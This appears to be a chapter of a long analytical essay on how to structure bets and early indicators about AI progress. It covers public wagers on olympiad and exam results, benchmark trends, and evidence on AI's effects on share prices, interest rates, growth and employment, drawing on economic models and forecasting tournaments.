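Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had disagreed for years about how suddenly AI would advance, but they struggled to find a prediction on which they differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

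They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, since he had given the result twice Christiano's probability. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky's judgement twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI won, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. This scoring works well for two people who both think an event unlikely, and it ties up no money. Christiano later agreed with critics that nobody should literally double their trust in Yudkowsky over a question both men had thought about for a few hours.

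Unusually, Christiano also stated in advance how a gold medal would change his long-run forecast. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. That is a large change, but he thought a gold medal improbable, so the question was worth only about 0.007 bits to him by the value-of-information formula, hardly more than the routine test in the earlier example. He added that the question had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky, partly because there was almost no trend in AI theorem-proving to extrapolate.

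Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result, and Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* paid out that December. A gold medal in 2025 would have surprised people in 2022, when Christiano made his forecast, but it was much less surprising by the time it happened. A Google system had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and the price on Manifold was above 80% about five months before the contest.

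Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further and attributes much of the result to luck in which problems were set. On a difficulty scale used by the coach of the American team, five of that year's problems rated 25 or below, and the sixth, which no AI system solved, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40, so the medal showed little new ability, although the models did write five complete proofs with no logical gaps and only one submission each.

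Christiano had foreseen this. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and worried that an AI might win gold because one of several contests had easy problems. He also wrote that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but by less. By that reasoning, his probability for 2040 should have risen by less than 15 percentage points. Bettors on a contest with few questions could reduce the effect of which questions come up by requiring a particular level of difficulty or averaging results over several years.

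### Caplan's exams

ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on a labour economics exam that Caplan had set in 2022. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise and saw no reason to expect AI to be different. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) describes his even-money wager with Barnett, who had to pay his $500 up front. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI gets at least an A− on five of them. He can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks a question or grade is unfair.

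Within three months, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, independent of the others, it would get five or more As out of six only 11% of the time, so he had reason to think the odds were excellent. But the six results are far from independent, because a model that can write one good economics answer can usually write others.

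Caplan suspected that his blog post had ended up in the model's training data. To rule this out, he gave GPT-4 an exam for a course he had never taught. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the top mark in the class.

One exam is still a noisy measure. Barnett ran the labour economics exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and gave the model 66. In his run, GPT-4 answered "true" to a question about student loans and got full marks, while in Caplan's run it answered "false" and got four out of ten. Requiring five As out of six makes the bet harder to win by luck, but it also gives Caplan more chances to be strict, since he marks the papers.

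In 2023 Caplan refused to concede because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. The formal test hasn't taken place yet, but he will almost certainly lose, since traders on Manifold gave him a 7% chance in early 2025 and models have improved a lot since then. The 2023 result surprised him, and he called the software a true exception to his rule about new technologies. It didn't change his view of AI's effect on the economy, since he later made his bet with Karnofsky on world output. A reader of the original wager had already objected that, apart from helping students cheat, passing exams has little economic value.

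### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to bet on something closer to general intelligence. Marcus is a scientist and critic of generative AI (not the Marcus who bet on AI revenue), and Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI shortly before the bet. They published their terms in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the deadline.

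| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

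Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Marcus loses, and Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Brundage loses. These odds imply a 91% probability that Brundage wins. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. By their estimate he was making a very bad bet, but he stood to lose less than the odds suggest, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever won. If Brundage loses, he gives up only the choice of charity.

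The bettors left out tasks that need a robot, partly so that hardware wouldn't decide the result. An AI might be able to do a task that nobody has tried it on, so a panel of judges will decide whether the task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This gives the judges a great deal of discretion, especially over what counts as Pulitzer quality.

The wager is still open with about a year to go. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that AI was still weak at prize-worthy writing and still tended to make things up. He had twice offered to bet Musk $1 million against his predictions of superhuman AI, and Musk had not replied.

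Brundage could miss both literary tasks and still win, but he would then need all the others. The mathematical task looks promising for him. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, with a version for a proof checker. But the task is to convert other people's papers, which is a different job, and the revised terms require success on 20 out of 20. AI's mathematical results might also persuade the judges that it can make discoveries of Nobel quality. The wager could then depend on the tasks that seem easier, since a system that invents facts would fail several of them.

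### How fast tests have fallen

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve all its puzzles, while the best models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's model on the standard setup. If two people had bet against each other in March on whether a model would score 90% by the end of the year, without specifying the setup, each could now claim to have won.

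Mathematics has moved even further beyond olympiad level. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

AI passing a test can still be surprising if it happens much sooner than the trend implied. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how experts' AGI forecasts lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd had meant his own figures for the end of 2026 to continue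 the trend, but they were too low.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, a forecast of the length of software task that a model can finish half the time. In January the trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the author forecast 24 to allow for some acceleration. By early March that forecast already looked much too low.

This suggests a better wager than whether AI will pass a test. The two sides can extend the past trend to the deadline and bet on whether the result will beat it by an agreed margin, as with a share index. In January 2026, a threshold of 20 hours would have tested almost nothing, but one of 60 hours would have tested whether progress was speeding up. The optimist would still have to explain why faster progress on software makes a transformed economy more likely.

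### Four per cent unemployment

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, within half a point of its level when Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer. Over the same period, AI went from failing school mathematics to solving problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. These abilities did not put large numbers of people out of work almost at once, though they might still do so later. This supports Barnett's decision not to treat a lost bet on tests as proof that economic change was close.

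Tests could still be useful as early evidence. Many of the most impressive results were only weeks old in November, and even someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 could have predicted 4.0% for 2026. Very few people earn a living by proving theorems, so AI could take over all of pure mathematics without visibly changing the national figure.

### Single tests, baskets and real work

A single test is easy to settle, but its result may depend on an easy exam or flawed questions. Barnett found such faults in MATH and APPS only after he had bet on them. A basket of tasks reduces the influence of any one test, though the number required matters as much as the tasks themselves. Barnett and Besiroglu bet against at least two of seven items happening, so they could win only if at least six failed. Marcus bet against AI completing at least eight of ten tasks, so he wins if it fails at three.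 If the items are independent and equally likely, an even-money bet on at least two of seven breaks even when each has a 23% chance. For at least eight of ten, each needs a 74% chance at even money, or 89% at the odds Brundage accepted.

Combining several items in a basket doesn't remove the trend they share, so it helps to include items that depend on different things. The dishwasher and the Tesla were the only items on the 2022 list that required AI to work reliably in the physical world, and they went unmet the longest.

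Real work is closer than tests to what matters for the economy, mainly because employers need reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, models would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided that the tasks needed few new ideas and the results were easy to check. At 90% reliability, it predicted success on tasks that take hours or days. Bets on the 50% and 90% figures could have opposite winners, and a company deciding whether to replace its programmers would care much more about the 90% figure.

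Even so, people who agree about what AI can do may disagree widely about its economic effects. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Barnett later put his median date for American economic growth above 5% at 2035 to 2040, while his colleague Ege Erdil put his at 2055 to 2060. Both had the same test scores, but Erdil gave more weight to AI's failures at simple, everyday tasks and thought those abilities would be harder to build than skill in mathematics or coding.

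Barnett and Erdil could learn more from a bet on ordinary paid work. They might draw 100 office jobs at random from a freelance marketplace, set a budget for each, and have clients accept or reject the results without knowing who did the work. Erdil would have to reconsider his main reason for expecting a long wait if AI completed 95 of the jobs within budget, and Barnett couldn't blame the test if AI failed at 30.

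## What AI does to share prices, interest rates, growth and employment

The five-year share bet assumed that transformative AI would raise an index's average log growth from 7% to 20% a year. That guess produced the 71% chance of a doubling and largely determined the odds. Bettors can estimate the no-AI case from a long historical record, but for the with-AI case they have to rely on economic models, market prices and the small effects AI has had so far. This evidence leaves much uncertain, and economists disagree even on whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates.

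### How faster growth can leave share prices unchanged

A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted because they arrive later. If investors expect dividends to grow at a yearly rate *g* forever, the price is *D*/(*r* − *g*), where *D* is next year's dividend and *r* is the yearly return investors require.

Suppose the shares in an index will pay $30 in dividends next year, and investors require an 8% annual return and expect dividends to grow 5% a year. The index is worth 30/(0.08 − 0.05), or $1,000. Then, because of AI, everyone comes to expect dividend growth of 7%. If investors still require 8%, the index triples to $3,000. But people who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so they may demand a higher return to hold shares. If the required return rises to 10%, the index is worth 30/(0.10 − 0.07), which is $1,000 again. If it rises to 11%, the index falls to $750.

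In the middle case, the news doesn't move the index, but once dividends actually grow at 7%, the index does too. After five years it is 10% higher than it would have been at 5% growth. An optimist who has bet on the index doubling therefore can't count on a jump when investors come to share his view. He may need the profits to arrive before the deadline, and dividends would have to grow almost 15% a year to double the index in five years on their own.

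Shareholders may also get little of the gain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which output in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI and income from capital is 81% above. However, the economy has 56% more capital, which investors had to pay for, so income per unit of capital rises by only about 16%. If firms could add capital without raising its cost, output would be 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher, but owners of capital would still earn 6.5% a year.

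That model assumes competitive markets, so it leaves out the monopoly profits that investors in AI companies may be hoping for. Even if those profits appear, they could go to private or foreign companies outside the index.

### A 4% yearly chance of a boom

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer AI's effect from what companies spend on it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and about $380 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026.

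The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps (a "boom"), and firms then want to increase their capital in the same proportion. The five companies started with roughly $620 billion of AI capital, a quarter of which wears out each year. On the paper's figures, which include estimates for 2026 and 2027, they will invest $2,452 billion over four years. If they are spending sensibly, the sector's productivity must have risen about 2.7-fold.

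Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

These probabilities are not findings. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will happen.

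For the years after 2030, they estimate the probability of a boom from share valuations. Long-term inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.7%, and adding an assumed 5% reward for risk gives a required return of about 8%. The dividend yield on the S&P 500 was 1.06% in May 2026. Since the dividend yield equals the required return minus the expected growth rate of dividends (*r* − *g*), investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. Each boom raises AI productivity by 169%, so the yearly probability of a boom would have to be 7/169, or about 4%, to supply that growth.

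The 4% figure depends heavily on the inputs. If investors require only 3% for risk, the same calculation gives 2.7%. If ordinary sources also contribute 2.5 points of dividend growth, roughly the rate at which share prices have grown after inflation since 1871, the result falls to 1.3%.

Later in the same paper, Wachter and Wachter let the required return respond to AI. They choose preferences under which the price of a claim on the economy's consumption is 49.5 times that consumption, however likely a boom is. On those assumptions, as in the $1,000 example, a high valuation is no evidence of a coming boom, and the 4% depends on the assumed return of 8%.

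They also warn that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that companies racing for the same market may together build too much. The investment figures are better evidence of what managers believe than of what AI will do. Someone who still accepts the 4% should put the chance of a boom within five years at 18%. In their scenarios, one extra boom raises GDP by about 14% over several years, which probably wouldn't be enough for MacAskill's side to win its bet with Moll.

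### What long-dated options reveal

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a given date. Traders can buy options on the S&P 500 that run for several years, and their prices show what people will pay for a chance at very large gains.

To bet on a single outcome, a trader can buy a call with a strike of 12,000 and sell one with a strike of 12,100. The pair pays $100 if the index finishes above 12,100 and nothing if it finishes below 12,000. Suppose the pair costs $1.60, and a safe bond that pays $100 on the same date costs $88. The implied probability that the index finishes above about 12,000 is then 1.60/88, or 1.8%.

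That invented price gives a realistic answer. *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, a forum post written when the index stood at about 6,100, argued that options on a near-doubling were cheap, especially for anyone who expected rapid AI progress. A commenter calculated that market prices implied a 1.8% chance of the index passing 12,000 by December 2028. In the post's data since 1927, the index had doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods. That is only about four overlapping periods, but the earlier no-AI assumptions give a higher figure of 11%.

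The option traders weren't necessarily too pessimistic. Someone who sells a call can hedge by holding shares, so the call's price depends on the safe interest rate, not on how fast people expect shares to rise. If average log growth is 2% instead of 7%, and volatility is 14%, the bell curve gives 1.7%, very close to the market's figure. Put another way, if a dollar is half as useful to investors after a doubling, they will price a 4.3% chance at 2.2%.

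An option price is therefore a poor forecast, but people can trade at it, so bettors should check it before agreeing on odds. The optimist and sceptic in the five-year doubling bet agreed on odds of 31.7%. If five-year options are anywhere near as cheap as the four-year ones were, the optimist could buy the same payoff for a small fraction of that. The sceptic could then take the optimist's bet, hedge with options, and make money whatever AI does.

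Commenters warned of wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and of awkward taxes. Options can also gain value for reasons unrelated to AI. One commenter estimated that a call costing $170, with a strike of 10,000 and an expiry in December 2029, would be worth $370 if traders came to expect volatility of 20% instead of 15%. Someone who has to hold the option until it expires needs the index itself to rise. From its level on 1 December 2026, the index would have to rise 62% to reach 12,000.

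Option prices can't supply the baseline *b*, because they already include whatever chance traders give AI. Suppose option prices, after every correction for risk, imply a 20% chance of a doubling. If a doubling has a 71% chance when transformative AI arrives, that 20% fits both a *b* of 17% with a 5% chance of AI and a *b* of 10% with a 16% chance of AI, so the price alone can't determine *b*. Prices from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would reflect a smaller chance of AI, but they would also reflect that year's interest rates and worries.

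### Would transformative AI raise interest rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in early 2023 that bonds are a better guide than shares to what markets expect, because a share price can't reflect the danger that AI kills everyone. Their argument uses a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

*r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and *g* is the growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, partly because they might not be alive later. *σ* measures how strongly they want to keep consumption steady over time.

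If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they want to spend some of that wealth today, so they save less and borrow more. If they expect to be dead, they also have little reason to save. Both expectations push up the interest rate. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a 20% chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise that year's rate from 3% to about 7.7%.

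The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. The researchers also found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, though they cautioned that the data points overlap and the countries' growth rates move together.

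The main reply is that people who expect extinction or enormous wealth have no reason to bet on interest rates, because the winnings would be of little use to them. They might spend more of their savings, but many millions of people would have to do so to move the rate. On this view, low rates reflect what ordinary savers expect and are weak evidence of what the best-informed investors believe. The reply is strongest for sudden, extreme outcomes, because an investor who expects several years of fast growth first, with property rights intact, would still want the money.

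Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth takes more than one form. If part of it consists of new kinds of goods, people may want to save to buy them.

Economic models can show AI either raising or lowering interest rates. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who expect AI push rates up well before it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In that model, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

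### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for a reaction to AI model releases in the yields on US government bonds. They followed yields from 30 trading days before to 30 days after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. To see whether the changes could be chance, they repeated the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

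Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The formula predicts higher yields if investors took each release as news of faster growth or greater danger.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result that extreme about 0.7% of the time with a window of 15 days either side, and 4% of the time with 30 days. The other 13 releases had no significant effect. For all 30 releases together, the figure with the longer window is 13%, so the pooled result is less secure.

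The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved the same way when the forecasts changed, in either direction, as they did on random dates. This is some evidence that good news about AI doesn't reliably raise a stock index.

In the simplest model, the falls would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It seems unlikely that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much more pessimistic about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations.

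In Maresca's account, AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while people who mainly hold safe bonds expect to lose income and save more as a precaution. Another possibility is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger part of what they receive and so increase the demand for bonds.

A third explanation is that faster growth improves public finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that growth raises tax revenue far more than government spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, only about 0.01 points of extra growth would produce the 0.09-point fall in yields that the paper cites from an earlier version of the bond study. Andrews and Farboodi found little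 change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against this explanation, although better public finances might also lower yields by reducing expected inflation.

The effect on yields also seems to depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep private but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. None of the explanations above obviously predicts this difference.

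Interest rates are therefore a bad measure for a wager. Two people could agree that transformative AI will arrive in 2032 and still take opposite sides on whether yields will rise. Other influences have also moved rates much more than AI has so far. The 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, a change about 16 times the size of the average fall around a model release, and nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. The rate has since risen to the 2.7% that Wachter and Wachter used, which could reflect growing expectations of AI or heavier government borrowing.

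### Growth of 2%, 5% or 15%

Economists agree that transformative AI would raise growth, but they differ widely on how much. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, set out three scenarios in September 2026. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and ask how many of them AI could affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, how much it raises productivity each time, and how often it replaces the worker.

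| Scenario | Tasks done with AI in 2030 | GDP above its no-AI path | Growth in the year to 2030 | Workers' share of income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 60% | 3.8% |
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 59% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 56% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 32.4% | 15.4% | 45% | 11.9% |

The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. All start from the same estimates for mid-2026, which put the share of tasks done with AI at about 1.4%. Almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027, so Manheim and Grilo's bet on unemployment in 2027 will end about when the scenarios begin to separate. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, but that other shocks could hide the early signs.

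In the extreme scenario, MacAskill would narrowly win his bet with Moll. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, so output grows by 16.6% in ordinary terms and by about 16% per person, compared with the bet's threshold of 15%. A mild slowdown in the same year would reverse the result. Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment stays well below the 18% limit that deBoer offered Alexander.

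Moll himself thinks growth of that kind is very unlikely. His essay with the economist Alex Imas, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, responds to predictions from people in the AI industry of growth ranging from 10% a year to a doubling every year. According to OODA Loop's summary, the essay concludes that such growth is "extremely unlikely over the next 10-15 years".

Many economists expect growth well below 10% a year even if AI technology does extremely well. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their typical forecast for long-run growth was 3.5% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, expects AI to add only modestly to growth for some time. His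 view doesn't contradict the 15% figure, which belongs to a scenario rather than a forecast, so the figure shouldn't be taken as what its authors expect.

Growth is faster in other models. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes one in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists another, by Korinek and Suh, in which full automation within 20 years brings growth of about 18% and a collapse in wages.

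Part of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. When tasks depend on each other and some become cheap, the others limit output. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly strong dependence of this kind. Under the same assumption, and with wages and the cost of capital held fixed, a simple calculation shows that the economy could produce about twice as much if AI made tasks worth 30% of spending free. This gain happens only once, so although output would double in under five years at the extreme scenario's growth rate, growth would then slow unless AI took over more tasks. Whether growth reaches double digits depends on both the size of the gain and how quickly it arrives.

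### A bet on GDP is also a bet on adoption

In the extreme scenario, AI could handle about four-fifths of cognitive work by 2030, and people use it for 60% of what it can do. If they used it for only 20%, as in the modest scenario, the productivity gain would be about a third as large, and growth would almost certainly fall short of 15%. Moll would then win the bet, even though the AI systems were just as capable. Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that if "nobody uses it, then it's not going to have an economic impact".

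An optimist who gives AI an 80% chance of reaching that level of ability, a 50% chance of wide use if it does, and a 50% chance of then raising growth above the threshold in time should give the bet a 20% chance of winning. A sceptic could accept the first and last of these figures but give wide use only a 10% chance, which brings the total to 4%. The two would then be betting mostly on whether managers adopt AI and regulators allow it. Disagreements of this kind seem to be usual, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from what they thought capable AI would do to it than from how fast they thought AI would improve.

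That may be what two people want to bet on. If not, they can add a separate wager on adoption. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The figure overstates how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it relies on AI for very few tasks. But the bureau publishes it regularly, and a recession wouldn't obviously reverse its trend.

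GDP is also a problematic measure in the early years because data centres add to output while companies are building them, whether or not the AI inside ever proves useful. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, AI investment supplied about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the end of 2025. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can for this reason overstate AI's immediate contribution, while understating its wider effect on productivity. A bet with a growth threshold of 4% could therefore pay the optimist for a building boom, though this hardly matters at a threshold of 15%.

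### Workers more and less exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known study comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

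Critics accept much of the pattern but question whether AI caused it. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines weren't strongly linked to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. This weakens the AI explanation, since a firm that doesn't use AI can't be replacing its trainees with it, although it might be hiring less in anticipation of AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had been broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

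If a 13% gap can open in about three years for reasons other than AI, then a bet on another 13% gap among young workers has a substantial *b*. A bet with a lower *b* would have to specify a larger gap, or one that covers workers of all ages.

The Anthropic scenarios give a rough idea of how large the effect on jobs could be. They treat management, professional, sales and office jobs as exposed, which covers 62% of workers. The published figures for jobs, wages and unemployment imply that employment in that group falls by about 1% relative to other workers by 2030 in the modest scenario, 8% in the substantial one and 31% in the extreme one. But a bet on jobs could miss the effect entirely if employers cut pay instead of staff. The table shows what happens in the extreme scenario when wages in exposed jobs adjust at different speeds.

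| How fast wages adjust | Jobs, exposed relative to other workers | Total pay, exposed relative to other workers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −5% | −68% |
| Half the gap each year | −31% | −54% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | −38% | −48% |

Total pay (the number of jobs multiplied by the average wage) is the better measure because it falls by about half or more in every row, while the change in jobs ranges from very small to very large. Relative pay falls by about 14% in the substantial scenario and by 2% in the modest one, so a threshold of 30% would separate the extreme scenario from the other two.

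Another candidate is workers' share of national income, which falls from 60% to between 41% and 49% in the extreme scenario, depending on how easily firms can add capital. The average wage, by contrast, could be anything from 9% below its no-AI path to 30% above it. Even in the substantial scenario, workers' share falls four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A fall to 50% by 2030 would be very hard to explain without AI.

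All of these figures depend on robots not improving much before 2030. If robots did improve a lot, AI would also hold down pay in construction and care work, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Workers' share of income would still fall, so a bet that either measure crosses its threshold would cover both possibilities. Before agreeing on 30%, the parties would need to check how much relative pay has moved over past four-year periods. They could also apply the Danish test, requiring the gap to be wider at firms that use AI than at other firms.

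## Experiments on choosing informative early questions

Anyone who picks an early result to bet on is guessing what would change people's minds. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has run experiments in which forecasters make that guess explicitly. Most of these experiments used a long-run question about an AI catastrophe, so the early questions that scored best may be poor choices for a bet on growth, but the methods for finding and scoring questions apply to both topics.

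### Four months of argument about growth

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. They forecast threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons and debated in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good reasoning. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-run questions, so they rewarded people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

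One XPT question was whether the world's yearly output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% before 2100. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that after months of debate the final medians were 2.75% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that gaps like this may persist because the two sides start from different beliefs rather than because of their views on AI. That would be fairly good news for bettors, since two people who differ only in their starting probabilities can converge after seeing enough early results.

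The 25% comes from only five AI experts, though. In the months after the tournament, the institute surveyed a larger group on the same growth question. The median among 23 AI experts was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The survey involved no discussion and no reward for accuracy, but much of the tournament's gap between AI experts and superforecasters may be due to which five experts answered.

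The survey also asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as growth past the same 15% line. The AI experts' median was 15%, although they had given the same event only 5% by 2100. Anyone who gives an event a 15% chance by 2070 has to give it at least that by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Perhaps the label made people think about AI, while the bare growth question made them think about economic history. Bettors should probably consider a resolution criterion under both descriptions before they agree on odds, since the difference between 5% and 15% can determine whether they bet at all.

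Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to agreement on when advanced AI will arrive. The spread of their estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

### Accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* used them to check whether the most accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of the long run, which onlookers could then have given more weight. It found no shared view, as every correlation between accuracy and long-run forecasts of risk was close to zero and none was statistically significant.

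A real connection is therefore still possible. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or measures that moved slowly, so a skilled forecaster had little chance to stand out. Predicting no change was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, and so was extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

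The questions on AI separated the superforecasters from the specialists. AI systems won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. AI also reached scores on three written tests that superforecasters had given probabilities of 7% to 20% and specialists 21% to 44%. The product of the four likelihood ratios favours the specialists by about 65 to 1. But the same few years of progress in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence with a ratio between 2 and 4.

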